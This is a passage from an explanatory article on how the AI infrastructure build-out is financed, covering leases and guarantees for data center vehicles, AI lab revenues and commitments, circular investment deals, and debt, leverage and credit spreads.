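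The structure is similar to Hyperion's, but the guarantee comes from the chip company Broadcom. If Anthropic stops paying rent for a set period, the vehicle sells the chips. Broadcom then covers in full any shortfall on the first two tranches, which make up $30 billion of the debt. The third tranche has no such protection, which helps explain its higher interest rate.

In March, Van Nieuwerburgh noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had no public credit ratings and could not support financing on this scale alone. They usually rent from a hyperscaler, whose credit then supports the borrowing. Here Broadcom, a supplier, provides that support instead. Because Broadcom profits from AI chip sales, a slump in demand could hurt it at the same time as its guarantee came due.

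Meta's guarantee applies if the tenant chooses to leave at the end of a term, while Broadcom's applies if the tenant stops paying. Hyperion's lenders would depend on Meta's credit in either case. If Anthropic failed, the senior lenders would still have a claim on Broadcom.

SpaceX signed another kind of chip lease on 1 December. *SpaceX Signs $51.3 Billion GPU Lease With Apollo* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an entity managed by an Apollo affiliate will buy up to $51.3 billion of Nvidia equipment and lease it to SpaceX in batches, each for about five years. SpaceX pays 15% of each batch's cost before the entity buys it, then repays one nineteenth of the rest each quarter, at a rate of 8.28%.

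After 19 installments SpaceX will have repaid the full cost, so the financiers do not need the used chips to be worth anything as long as it keeps paying. The lease also leaves much less off the balance sheet than Hyperion's. The commitment belongs in the footnotes until the first deliveries, which should come in the first half of 2027. From then on, SpaceX should have to record close to the full amount it owes on each batch.

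### Do these structures share the risk?

One argument for project vehicles is that they match long-lived assets with long-term debt. This is largely true of Hyperion, where the buildings and power equipment can reasonably support a loan that ends in 2049, and Meta has kept the chips out of the vehicle. Long-term debt also suits life insurers, because they owe their customers money over decades. It would be less suitable for a bank that relied on short-term deposits.

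Meta, the tenant, is also financially strong. It generated $32.2 billion of operating cash in the first quarter of 2026 alone, more than ten times Hyperion's yearly rent. Van Nieuwerburgh expects bringing in more kinds of investor could diversify AI infrastructure funding, even though it does not reduce the total risk.

The claim that Meta shares its risk with outsiders is harder to defend. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than the threshold, Meta pays the difference. 董 reports that the Beignet bonds trade at about the same level as Meta's own bonds. Investors would want a higher return if they expected to bear the risk of an empty data center.

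Outside investors carry some risk, but Meta has kept most of the risk that matters to lenders. Blue Owl's funds must pay 80% of the agreed development costs, and they could lose money if the campus was worth less than Meta's appraised figure or if the guarantee's conditions were not met. They would gain if the campus rose in value and Meta left.

Meta also pays extra for the arrangement through higher rent. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the debt's yield was at least one percentage point higher than Meta would have paid on its own bonds. That adds more than $5 billion of interest over the life of the debt.

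Meta says it accepts this cost for flexibility. It does not know how much computing capacity it will need in the 2030s, and the short leases let it give up properties it no longer wants. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the main benefit is to Meta's share price. Investors value Meta more like a fast-growing software company than an owner of infrastructure, and he argues that keeping that valuation is worth far more than the extra interest, though he does not estimate the gain. His argument also requires shareholders to overlook commitments that Meta discloses in the footnotes to its accounts, which some of them surely read.

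The guarantee also limits Meta's flexibility, because it gives Meta a strong reason to stay if the value of the campus collapses. Suppose the campus was worth half of the initial $28 billion threshold when the first term ended. Leaving would cost Meta $14 billion, more than the $12.31 billion it would pay to stay for another four years at the same rent. The threshold will have fallen somewhat by then, and staying would leave Meta with a smaller guarantee to honor later. Meta can leave cheaply if the campus has kept its value, which is also when the owners could most easily find another tenant or buyer.

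The exit clauses at Hyperion look fairly safe for lenders as long as Meta can pay. Such clauses become dangerous if the guarantor's finances weaken at the same time as data centers lose value, or if the lease has no guarantee.

### An example project

Real deals differ too much to compare easily, so an example in round numbers helps. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, with $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment.

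Suppose a project vehicle spends $4 billion on a data center's site, building and power supply, and $6 billion on chips and other computing equipment. To fund the $10 billion total, it borrows $8 billion and its owners put in $2 billion, so its leverage (assets divided by equity) is five. Its only income is rent from a single tenant.

This vehicle has less leverage than Hyperion's borrower, but most of what it owns will wear out or become obsolete much sooner. If the chips are worth nothing after six years, the vehicle will be left with property that cost $4 billion. To reduce its debt to that amount by then, it has to repay $4 billion, or about $670 million a year on top of interest. If the tenant left after four years, the vehicle would still owe about $5.3 billion, and the chips would have only two years of useful life left.

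## Can AI revenues service the debt, and how much of them comes from inside the industry?

The vehicle in that example can repay its lenders only if the tenant pays the rent. A hyperscaler can pay from its other businesses, but an AI lab has to get the money from customers or investors, and some of those investors also sell it chips and computing power. Lenders therefore need to know how much the labs earn and how much of the industry's revenue originally came from customers outside it.

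### What the labs earn

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's figures come from the amended prospectus for its planned stock market listing, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's come from investor documents described by *The Wall Street Journal*, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The year-earlier comparison comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026).

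| July–September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Revenue compared with a year earlier | About 12 times | Almost 3 times |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Costs the adjusted result leaves out | Stock pay; $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations | $2.6 billion of stock pay |

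OpenAI and Anthropic are growing at a similar rate, but only Anthropic's revenue exceeds its costs. OpenAI's revenue and adjusted loss imply costs of $20.9 billion, so its revenue covered about 48% of its costs, compared with 40% in the second quarter. Anthropic's revenue was about 118% of its costs on a similar measure.

OpenAI has to cover the rest from investors or savings. This gap doesn't exactly match the cash it used up, because OpenAI records costs and pays them at different times. Very roughly, a cloud company can attribute half of what OpenAI pays it to people who use OpenAI's products.

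Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million before those adjustments. It attributes the loss mainly to the donation charge and to $5.0 billion of computing power bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of its convertible notes, which are debt that holders can exchange for shares. That charge has little bearing on whether Anthropic can pay its rent.

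Revenue that grows this fast is hard to forecast, even for the company earning it. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Annualized revenue is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year. Four times OpenAI's third-quarter revenue is $40 billion, so OpenAI must have based even the $50 billion figure on higher sales by the end of the quarter or on expected growth.

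Much of this revenue could also shrink quickly. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for each token (the small pieces of text that a model processes), and a smaller part from subscriptions. Customers who pay by use can cut their spending in an afternoon, while Anthropic's own contracts for computing power run for years.

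The two labs' revenue is still too small to support the industry's build-out on its own. If the 2026 capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta depreciates at the rate Alphabet's accounts suggest, it will lose roughly $85–115 billion of value a year. The labs' revenue is running at about $108 billion a year. All of it would roughly cover the depreciation on one year's purchases, with little or nothing left for electricity, staff or interest. The hyperscalers do have many other customers, and some of their capex has nothing to do with AI.

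### What the labs have promised to pay

A cloud company's backlog is revenue under contract that it has not yet earned. Much of the AI backlog consists of AI labs' commitments to buy computing power. Google, for example, can count on the revenue from Anthropic's commitment for as long as Anthropic can pay.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Rijo reports that the commitments extend over about two decades, so they average $45 billion a year, or two thirds of the current pace of revenue, though the actual payments may be much less evenly spread. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

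One lab has therefore committed to more than $800 billion, the top of the scale on the BIS's chart of announced AI deals, which uses data up to April. The two figures may not cover the same things, but the BIS's data on the sector's commitments are now badly out of date.

Google's share of the spending Anthropic has promised is about $121.3 billion, up from the $114.5 billion in the prospectus a week earlier. Alphabet could manage without this money, because the total over the whole contract is less than Alphabet's operating cash flow for the first nine months of 2026.

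Oracle depends far more on a single lab. In September 2025 it announced a five-year contract to sell OpenAI $300 billion of computing power, according to Neuberger Berman's *The AI Story Isn’t Going in Circles*. That averages $60 billion a year, or 1.5 times OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue, so OpenAI's current revenue would not cover the bill even if it had no other costs. Oracle's share price still rose 43% on the announcement.

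Oracle has to spend money before OpenAI's payments arrive. It agreed to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and if OpenAI later failed to pay, Oracle would still have paid for the chips. A large backlog shows that a customer has signed for computing power, but not that the customer can afford it. OpenAI's ability to pay Oracle depends on its future growth and on investors' willingness to fund it until then.

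### How a circular deal looks in the accounts

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab and receives shares worth $10 billion. The lab spends the money on the chip maker's chips, which cost $4 billion to make and last five years.

| | Chip maker | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Cash received | $10 billion for chips | $10 billion for shares |
| Cash paid | $10 billion for shares, $4 billion to make the chips | $10 billion for chips |
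| Profit and loss | $10 billion of revenue, $6 billion of profit | A cost of $2 billion a year for five years |
| Assets gained | $10 billion of shares | $10 billion of chips |

Both sets of accounts can be correct, since the chip maker did deliver the chips and does own the shares. But the $10 billion of revenue is not evidence of outside demand, because nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. The chip maker has in effect swapped chips for shares, and has $4 billion less cash than it started with.

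Outside demand appears only when the lab uses the chips to serve customers. If customers pay $3 billion a year, that covers the $2 billion of wear and leaves $1 billion for electricity and staff. If they pay $1 billion, the lab loses money on the chips, although the chip maker has already reported a $6 billion profit. If the lab then fails, the chip maker would write off its $10 billion of shares. After counting the earlier profit, its total loss would be $4 billion, which is what the chips cost to make.

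If the lab uses the chip maker's $10 billion as equity, borrows $20 billion and spends it all on chips, the chip maker reports $30 billion of revenue, two thirds of it paid for with lenders' money. The lenders may feel safer because the chip maker's investment would absorb losses first. But the chip maker gets its $10 billion back as soon as the lab buys the chips, while the lenders wait years to be repaid.

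Real loops can involve more companies. In September 2025, Nvidia signed an agreement to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to buy Nvidia's chips. OpenAI also had its contract with Oracle, which was buying chips from Nvidia. Some of Nvidia's money could therefore return to it through OpenAI and Oracle, and count as revenue at both Oracle and Nvidia.

Lee (2026), in *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가*, follows a loop that starts with borrowed money. The Japanese investor SoftBank sold bonds in September 2026 and used the proceeds to pay OpenAI the last $10 billion of its investment on 1 October. OpenAI uses such money to buy Nvidia chips and rent data centers, including from a SoftBank energy affiliate. OpenAI's accounts would show SoftBank's money as equity, but SoftBank still has to repay its bondholders.

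Nvidia has put more money into other companies too. Citing Nvidia's quarterly report, Lee finds that its stakes in them rose from $35.1 billion in January to $93.9 billion in July, though part of the increase may come from higher share prices rather than new investment. In August, Nvidia also guaranteed up to $105 billion of an OpenAI affiliate's payments for the site, power and buildings of an Ohio data center where Nvidia is the only chip supplier. If OpenAI ran into financial trouble, Nvidia could lose a customer and part of the value of its investments, and have to pay on the guarantee.

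### How common circular deals are

In June, the BIS had little more than a chart of announcements. On 1 October, five of its economists published a much more systematic count, *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026, BIS Bulletin 137). They started with 1,246 AI firms, from chip makers to application developers. They took the firms' investment deals from the PitchBook database and their supplier and customer links from FactSet, then checked for missing connections by hand.

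They found 972 investment relationships between AI firms in 2021–25. They call a relationship circular if the investor and the company it invests in also traded with each other at any point in those five years. By that test, 16.1% of the deals between AI firms were circular, but they made up 46.4% of the value. The average circular deal was therefore about four and a half times as large as the average of the others.

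In 64% of the circular relationships, the investor supplied the company it invested in, as in the chip maker example. The others include customers that invested in their suppliers and pairs of firms that sold to each other.

This definition is broader than the one used in the press, which tends to call a deal circular when the investment comes with a promise to buy from the investor. Frost and colleagues would also count a chip maker that bought a small stake in a start-up in 2021 and sold it chips in 2025, even if neither decision depended on the other. So 46.4% is not the share of AI investment that suppliers gave customers to spend on the suppliers' own products.

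The economists' method of measuring value pushes the figure up further. PitchBook does not show how much each investor contributed to a deal, so they count the whole deal as circular if any one AI investor trades with the company. If ten investors each put $1 billion into a lab and only one of them sells it chips, the entire $10 billion counts as circular.

The same problem affects the headline finding of Lee's article, that 55.2% of the investment in AI firms came from other AI firms. That figure is the share of investment, by value, made in deals that included at least one AI investor, and pension funds or venture capitalists may have supplied much of the money in those deals. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that about a quarter of investment in AI firms, by value, came in deals that included an AI investor with a trading link. Trading partners themselves must have put in less,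 perhaps much less.

Other gaps could instead lead to an undercount of circular deals. A count of investment deals could easily miss a guarantee like Nvidia's in Ohio, which is neither a share purchase nor a loan. A test based on pairs of companies can also miss a loop of three. If a chip maker invests in a lab that rents only from a cloud company, and the cloud company buys the chips, the chip maker and the lab may have no direct trade to record. The data also end in 2025, before many of the largest commitments.

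### Why a supplier might invest in its customer

Frost and colleagues see legitimate reasons for circular deals. A supplier is a well-informed investor because it sees how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the business is growing, often before an outside lender can. A company may also invest in another firm to secure an essential input, which is a sensible precaution when chips and computing power are scarce. But they warn that these relationships also carry macroeconomic risks and make the sector more opaque.

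But a supplier's investment is weaker evidence of confidence than it looks. In the example, the chip maker paid $10 billion for its shares but got the money back as payment for chips that had cost it $4 billion. It comes out ahead if the shares are worth more than $4 billion, whereas an outside investor who paid the same price would need them to be worth more than $10 billion.

That argument assumes the chip maker had no other buyer. If another customer would have paid $10 billion for the same chips, the chip maker has given up a real $10 billion sale, and its investment is as strong a sign of confidence as an outsider's would be. Circular deals are therefore less worrying while chips are scarce and much more worrying once supply catches up. Chip makers would be most tempted to make them when ordinary demand was weakening, and outsiders would then find it hardest to detect that weakness.

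The telecom boom that ended around 2000 is an unhappy precedent. Equipment makers lent their customers the money to buy equipment, and Lee reports that Frost and colleagues cite this example. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote in the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) in November that circular financing in the current deals "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

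### Why the industry might build too much

Even if all AI revenue came from outside customers, companies could build more than those customers will pay for. The BIS made this point with its investment-race model. A little algebra extends the textbook contest to any number of companies, though the result is an illustration and does not use the BIS's calibration.

Suppose *n* equal companies compete for a prize worth *V*. Each spends *x*, together they spend *X*, and a company's chance of winning is *x*/*X*. One more dollar of spending raises that chance by (*X* − *x*)/*X*², which is worth *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² to the company. It keeps spending until the extra dollar brings in exactly one dollar. Since the companies are equal, *x* = *X*/*n*, and the condition becomes

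*X* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

As a group, the companies keep only 1/*n* of the prize as profit, so their margin shrinks as more of them compete. Five companies spend 80% of the prize in total, as in the earlier example, and together lose money if the prize turns out more than 20% smaller than they expected. With ten companies, a shortfall of just over 10% is enough to cause a loss.

The average also doesn't show what happens to the losers. If one company takes the whole prize of $100, it makes $84, and the other four lose the $16 they each spent. Lenders to those four might not be repaid, even if AI is worth as much as everyone had hoped. A losing hyperscaler could repay its lenders from its other businesses, but a neocloud probably could not.

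The textbook contest understates the benefit of AI investment because it treats the prize as fixed, so spending only decides who gets it. More data centers also let people use more AI. *The AI investment race* (2026), published in July, sets out the full model behind the June chart. The paper includes that benefit and still finds that companies invest about 1.5 times the amount that would bring society the largest benefit after costs.

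Where demand is less elastic, cheaper AI attracts few additional customers, so new capacity mostly takes business from existing capacity, and over-investment rises to around three times the efficient amount. Debt and circular stakes make this worse in the model because companies can commit earlier to get a head start, then must sell specialized equipment in a bust, when few others want it.

The calibration is based on company accounts and disclosed deals, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that a few winners will take most of the market. The third-quarter results don't settle whether they will. Anthropic and OpenAI each grew by almost half in three months, so neither was obviously growing at the other's expense. But both need to keep buying computing power to stay competitive, as companies in the model do.

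### The case that revenue will be enough

Neuberger Berman argues that skeptics of circular deals may be overlooking what matters. As an asset manager, it benefits when investors stay calm, but there is a good case for its view.

Computing power is scarce, and both Anthropic and Microsoft are short of it. In one quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, more than 25% of its operating costs, on short-term contracts that it knew were expensive. A company does not do that unless it has customers waiting. Much of Anthropic's $895.4 billion commitment is for dedicated infrastructure that should replace these contracts, so some of the promised spending that alarms outsiders ought to lower its costs.

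The customers look real too. Over the past year, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, and about 250 of them each brought at least $10 million. Its net revenue retention is about 900%, so the customers it had a year ago now spend around nine times as much. OpenAI's revenue from businesses doubled in a single quarter and now makes up more than half of its total. Some of these customers may be AI start-ups spending their investors' money, and customer counts can't rule that out, but start-ups probably don't explain most of a twelvefold rise in revenue.

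Most importantly for lenders, the largest borrowers do not need revenue from the AI labs to service their debt. Alphabet earns its money mainly from advertising, and Amazon has a large retail business. Microsoft could pay interest on a great deal of debt even if every lab closed.

I expect this last argument to hold for anyone lending directly to Alphabet or Microsoft. It is much weaker for loans to Oracle, or to a vehicle whose only tenant is a lab. The shortage is also weaker evidence, because the debt will probably outlast it. In the BIS chapter, shortages are themselves a reason to worry, because companies respond by signing long contracts for future capacity and are stuck with them if demand falls short.

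### What would count as a disappointment

Lenders can have a problem even while AI revenues are growing, if those revenues grow more slowly than the payments due. That can happen if customers buy less than expected, prices drop, or the revenue arrives after the debt is due.

A hypothetical lab has annual revenue of $40 billion, about OpenAI's current pace. In two years it will owe its suppliers $60 billion a year for computing power, on which it can spend 60% of its revenue. It will therefore need annual revenue of $100 billion by then, and it plans to get there by growing 60% a year.

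| What happens | Revenue in two years | Available for suppliers | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue grows 60% a year, as planned | $102 billion | $61 billion | None |
| Revenue grows 30% a year | $68 billion | $41 billion | $19 billion |
| Use grows 60% a year, but prices fall 20% a year | $66 billion | $39 billion | $21 billion |
| The planned revenue arrives a year late | $64 billion | $38 billion | $22 billion |

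The lab's revenue rises by at least 60% over two years in every case, which would be strong growth in most industries. The shortfall is largest when the revenue arrives late, even though the forecast was wrong only about the date.

There are mild signs of each. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, though revenue growing 47% a quarter still more than quadruples in a year, and no company could have kept up the earlier rate for long. OpenAI's growth sped up over the same period, after what The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* describes as a slower spell.

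Prices are also falling. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, about a tenth less than it otherwise would have. Cheaper AI has so far brought in enough extra use to make up for the lower prices, and it may continue to do so.

Delays in revenue are harder to see from outside. Microsoft's suppliers have run late, which delays revenue because a data center earns nothing until it opens. OpenAI's $20 billion revision could also reflect a delay, if the sales it had expected are only late. A lab in that position can ask investors to cover the gap, and Anthropic, with $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit, could cover a large one itself. OpenAI depends more on its backers, some of which are also its suppliers. A slowdown in AI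 spending would leave those suppliers with less money to invest just when OpenAI needed it.

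## How leveraged is the AI build-out, and are lenders paid for the risk?

A revenue shortfall does more damage to a company that owes more, but published estimates of what the AI industry owes range from $305 billion to over $4 trillion. Much of that range exists because the estimates measure different things. Some cover the debt companies issue in a year, others cover outstanding debt, and the largest also include payments companies have promised or might have to make.

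Suppose a baker starts the year owing $27,000 on a van, borrows $10,000 for an oven and repays $7,000 of the van loan. The baker has issued $10,000 of debt this year and has $30,000 outstanding. The baker has also agreed to buy $60,000 of flour over five years and guaranteed a friend's $20,000 loan, bringing debt and commitments to $110,000. All three totals are correct, but whether the bakery looks healthy or reckless depends on which one a newspaper reports.

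### Issued, outstanding and committed

The largest total comes from the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank also expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025.

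The US Federal Reserve had published its own figures two weeks earlier, in a Financial Stability Report with a new section on data center leverage. The Fed's figures below come from *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Amount | What it measures | Whose debt or commitments | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $305 billion | AI-related bonds issued in 2026 | Hyperscalers | Bank of England |
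| Over $680 billion | Debt issued in 2026, up to October | All borrowers tied to "advanced computing" | Federal Reserve |
| About $800 billion | All debt on the balance sheet | Seven technology companies | Federal Reserve |
| Over $1.1 trillion | Public debt outstanding in October | All borrowers tied to "advanced computing" | Federal Reserve |
| Over $3 trillion | Leases not yet begun, purchase contracts and guarantees, but no debt | The same seven companies | Federal Reserve |
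| Just over $4 trillion | Debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities | Hyperscalers | Bank of England |

The Fed's seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the chip companies Broadcom and Nvidia. The Bank of England's hyperscalers are the first five of these plus SpaceX, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). Because the two lists overlap, adding the $3 trillion and the $4 trillion together would count most of the promises twice.

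Fed governor Michael Barr expects the seven companies' debt to pass $800 billion before the end of the year, while EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that it had already done so by mid-year. Barr's version is more likely to be right because it comes directly from a speech.

The Fed's $680 billion covers many more borrowers than the Bank of England's $305 billion, but it still omits some private deals. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Fed's figure includes public offerings and Rule 144A securities, which companies sell to large institutions without registering them with the securities regulator. It excludes placements under Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which borrowers usually negotiate directly with a few investors. The Fed acknowledges that private credit makes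 total debt harder to measure.

A yearly total also includes bonds that companies sell to repay old ones, so it can overstate how fast debt is growing. EconoTimes gives a market estimate of $599 billion for 2026, but it uses different definitions, so the $81 billion difference between the two figures does not represent any particular group of borrowers.

Even with these caveats, borrowing has grown very fast. The Fed's measure was $130 billion for all of 2023. In December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry forecasts that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. Under those forecasts, about half the money would come from outside the AI companies, mostly as debt, which implies average borrowing of somewhat less than $500 billion a year. Borrowers passed that amount in the first ten months of 2026.

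The hyperscalers' own bond issuance has also exceeded forecasts. The BIS charted their debt issuance, including a bank's projection for 2026, on a scale that stopped at $160 billion. The Bank of England now expects almost twice that amount, partly because its figure includes SpaceX.

Most of this debt appears to be very new, based on the Fed's two figures for advanced computing. If nearly all the $680 billion is still outstanding, it makes up about 60% of the $1.1 trillion total. Few of these loans have been through a recession or even a full cycle of chip replacement, so their low losses so far are weak evidence that they are safe.

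The $1.1 trillion is also about $300 billion more than the seven large companies owe in total. Other borrowers must therefore owe at least that much, and surely more, because not all of the seven companies' debt paid for AI. These borrowers include developers, neoclouds and project vehicles, few of which have another large business to repay lenders from.

The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers account for about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bond issuance (investment grade means a credit rating of BBB or better). The Fed estimates that advanced computing accounts for about 31% of investment-grade issuance by non-financial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed's figure is higher because the Fed counts more AI borrowers and leaves out banks, which issue many bonds.

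### Why $4 trillion is not an expected loss

A lender's expected loss is the amount at stake multiplied by the chance that the borrower defaults and the share the lender would then lose. With $100 million at stake, a 5% chance of default and a 40% loss in a default, the expected loss is $2 million. The Bank of England's $4 trillion is an estimate of only the amount at stake. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) describes it as a measure of obligations that could create exposure, not of recognized losses.

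Most of the payments would also buy something, such as computing power. If a hyperscaler committed $100 billion to computing power over ten years, but demand collapsed and it could resell that capacity for only $70 billion, it would lose $30 billion. Its shareholders would bear that loss first, and its lenders would lose money only if it could no longer pay them.

The totals also count payments due years from now at their full value. The Fed notes that its off-balance-sheet figures are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt. The real payment schedule is certainly uneven, but if $3 trillion of payments fell evenly over 15 years, their present value at a 6% discount rate would be about $1.9 trillion.

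The $3 trillion total, which Barr described as the obligations' "potential maximum nominal value", counts guarantees at or near their maximum. Meta's guarantee at Hyperion accounts for about $28 billion of that, but if there were a 20% chance that Meta would leave with the campus worth half its guaranteed value, the expected payment would be $2.8 billion.

Some of these commitments support debt that appears in the other totals. If a developer borrows $5 billion against a hyperscaler's lease, the loan counts toward the industry's debt and the lease counts toward the hyperscaler's commitments, although both depend on the same rent.

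The $4 trillion still carries risk, because guarantees tend to come due when data centers and chips are losing value, which is also when a hyperscaler would have most trouble reselling unwanted computing power. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet that summarized the Fed's report, adds that chip makers often guarantee the future value of chips that their customers have pledged as collateral, so a slump could hurt other chip makers in the same way as Broadcom. The average loss on these guarantees may be small, but many losses could occur at the same time.

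### Who is highly leveraged?

Leverage, measured as assets divided by equity, is useful for assessing a project vehicle that owns one building. It is less useful for Microsoft or Meta, because their balance sheets mostly do not record their most valuable assets, such as software and user networks, at market value. Lenders to such companies usually compare debt with the earnings or cash available to repay it.

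On that measure, Meta still owes little. At its first-quarter pace, its operations would generate enough cash to cover its $80.9 billion of long-term debt in under eight months. Including the leases that had not begun by October raises this to almost three and a half years, so analysts can disagree about whether the company is lightly indebted.

Oracle has the lowest credit rating of the five hyperscalers, and its ability to service its debt depends heavily on its contract with OpenAI. A low ratio of debt to expected revenue would reassure Oracle's lenders only if they also trusted OpenAI's forecasts.

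How fast a neocloud repays its debt can matter more than how much it borrows initially. Suppose a neocloud buys $10 billion of chips with $8 billion of debt, the chips lose a sixth of their original value each year, and the company keeps no profit. The table compares repaying $1 billion a year with repaying $1.6 billion.

| Years after purchase | Value of the chips | Leverage, repaying $1 billion a year | Leverage, repaying $1.6 billion a year |
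|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 billion | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | $8.3 billion | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| 2 | $6.7 billion | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | $5.0 billion | No equity left | 2.8 |

Both versions start with the same leverage. After three years, the slower payer owes lenders $5 billion against chips worth $5 billion, and a new model from Nvidia could push the chips' value below the debt. The faster payer still has $1.8 billion of equity, but it needs customers who pay enough to cover the larger installments.

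Project vehicles can begin with far more leverage than this. Hyperion's borrower has leverage of about ten. The vehicle that leases Google-designed chips to Anthropic has $34.5 billion of debt and $800 million of equity, for leverage of about 44. A fall of just over 2% in the value of its assets would wipe out that equity.

That figure overstates the risk to most of its lenders, because Broadcom guarantees all but $4.5 billion of the debt. If the unguaranteed lenders are also repaid last, they and the owner would absorb losses of up to 15% before the guaranteed lenders needed Broadcom. But if the chips lost a sixth of their value each year and the vehicle repaid no debt, that cushion would be gone in less than a year. The guaranteed lenders are therefore relying mainly on Anthropic's rent and Broadcom's guarantee.

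SpaceX's chip lease has a thicker cushion. Its upfront payment of 15% on each batch is equivalent to starting leverage of 6.7.

### How leverage stacks up

The project vehicle from the earlier example has $10 billion of assets, $8 billion of debt and $2 billion of equity, so its leverage is five. Its equity may also contain borrowed money. If the fund that owns the vehicle borrowed half of the $2 billion, its investors put in only $1 billion of their own. The fund's leverage is two, and the leverage of the whole structure is

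5 × 2 = 10.

A 10% fall in the value of the assets would therefore wipe out the investors' own money. The table shows who would bear larger losses if this vehicle were the fund's only asset.

| Fall in asset value | Left for the fund's investors | Left for the fund's lender | Left for the vehicle's lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| 10% | Nothing | $1.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
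| 15% | Nothing | $0.5 billion | $8.0 billion |
| 20% | Nothing | Nothing | $8.0 billion |
| 30% | Nothing | Nothing | $7.0 billion |

The vehicle's lenders start with the same protection whether or not the fund borrows, because they lose nothing until the assets have fallen by more than 20%. The fund's lender has taken over half of the owner's risk, perhaps without realizing how much debt ranks ahead of its loan.

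But the second loan can still hurt the vehicle's lenders in a crisis. Owners sometimes rescue a struggling project by putting in more money, and a fund that owes $1 billion elsewhere has less to spare. The fund's lender might also demand repayment and force it to sell its stake when there are few buyers.

Owners accept this risk because borrowing raises their return when the investment does well. Suppose the vehicle earns 8% on its $10 billion of assets before interest and pays 6% on its $8 billion of debt. It earns $800 million, pays $480 million of interest and has $320 million left, a 16% return on $2 billion of equity. If the fund has borrowed half of that equity at 8%, it pays $80 million of interest and keeps $240 million, a 24% return on its investors' $1 billion.

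If the assets earn only 5%, the vehicle has $20 million left after interest. An owner that didn't borrow earns 1%, while the fund that borrowed loses $60 million, or 6%, after paying its lender. This can happen even if the tenant pays every month's rent.

In this example, the vehicle reports leverage of five and the fund reports leverage of two, and both may look acceptable to their own lenders. No single set of accounts shows the combined leverage of ten. The totals published by the Fed and the Bank of England do not make clear how often data center owners borrow against their equity, because they add up amounts owed without tracing where the equity came from.

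### What lenders charge

A lender breaks even on the risk of default when the credit spread roughly equals the yearly chance of default multiplied by the share of the loan it would lose:

*s* ≈ *p*(1 − *R*),

where *s* is the spread, *p* the chance of default in a year and *R* the share the lender recovers. With a 2% chance of default and a 40% recovery, the lender needs a spread of 1.2 percentage points just to cover average losses. In practice it will want more, because AI loans could go bad at the same time and because some of them are difficult to sell.

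By this measure, investors in the largest technology companies were barely more worried by June. The BIS chart shows that credit default swap spreads rose by at most 0.2 percentage points on average. If lenders recover 40% of their money in a default, that implies an extra default risk of at most about one in 300 a year.

Only five of the 14 companies in that average are hyperscalers. The average is a poor guide to what Oracle should pay to borrow, and a worse one to what a new data center developer should pay.

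By November, the evidence was more mixed. According to Yicai's summary, the Fed found that corporate bond spreads were generally still below their long-run median. Investment-grade spreads had changed little since its previous report, even though AI borrowers were issuing almost a third of new investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies. Spreads on high-yield bonds, which have lower ratings, had widened slightly. The Bank of England found wider spreads among lower-rated borrowers linked to AI, according to EconoTimes.

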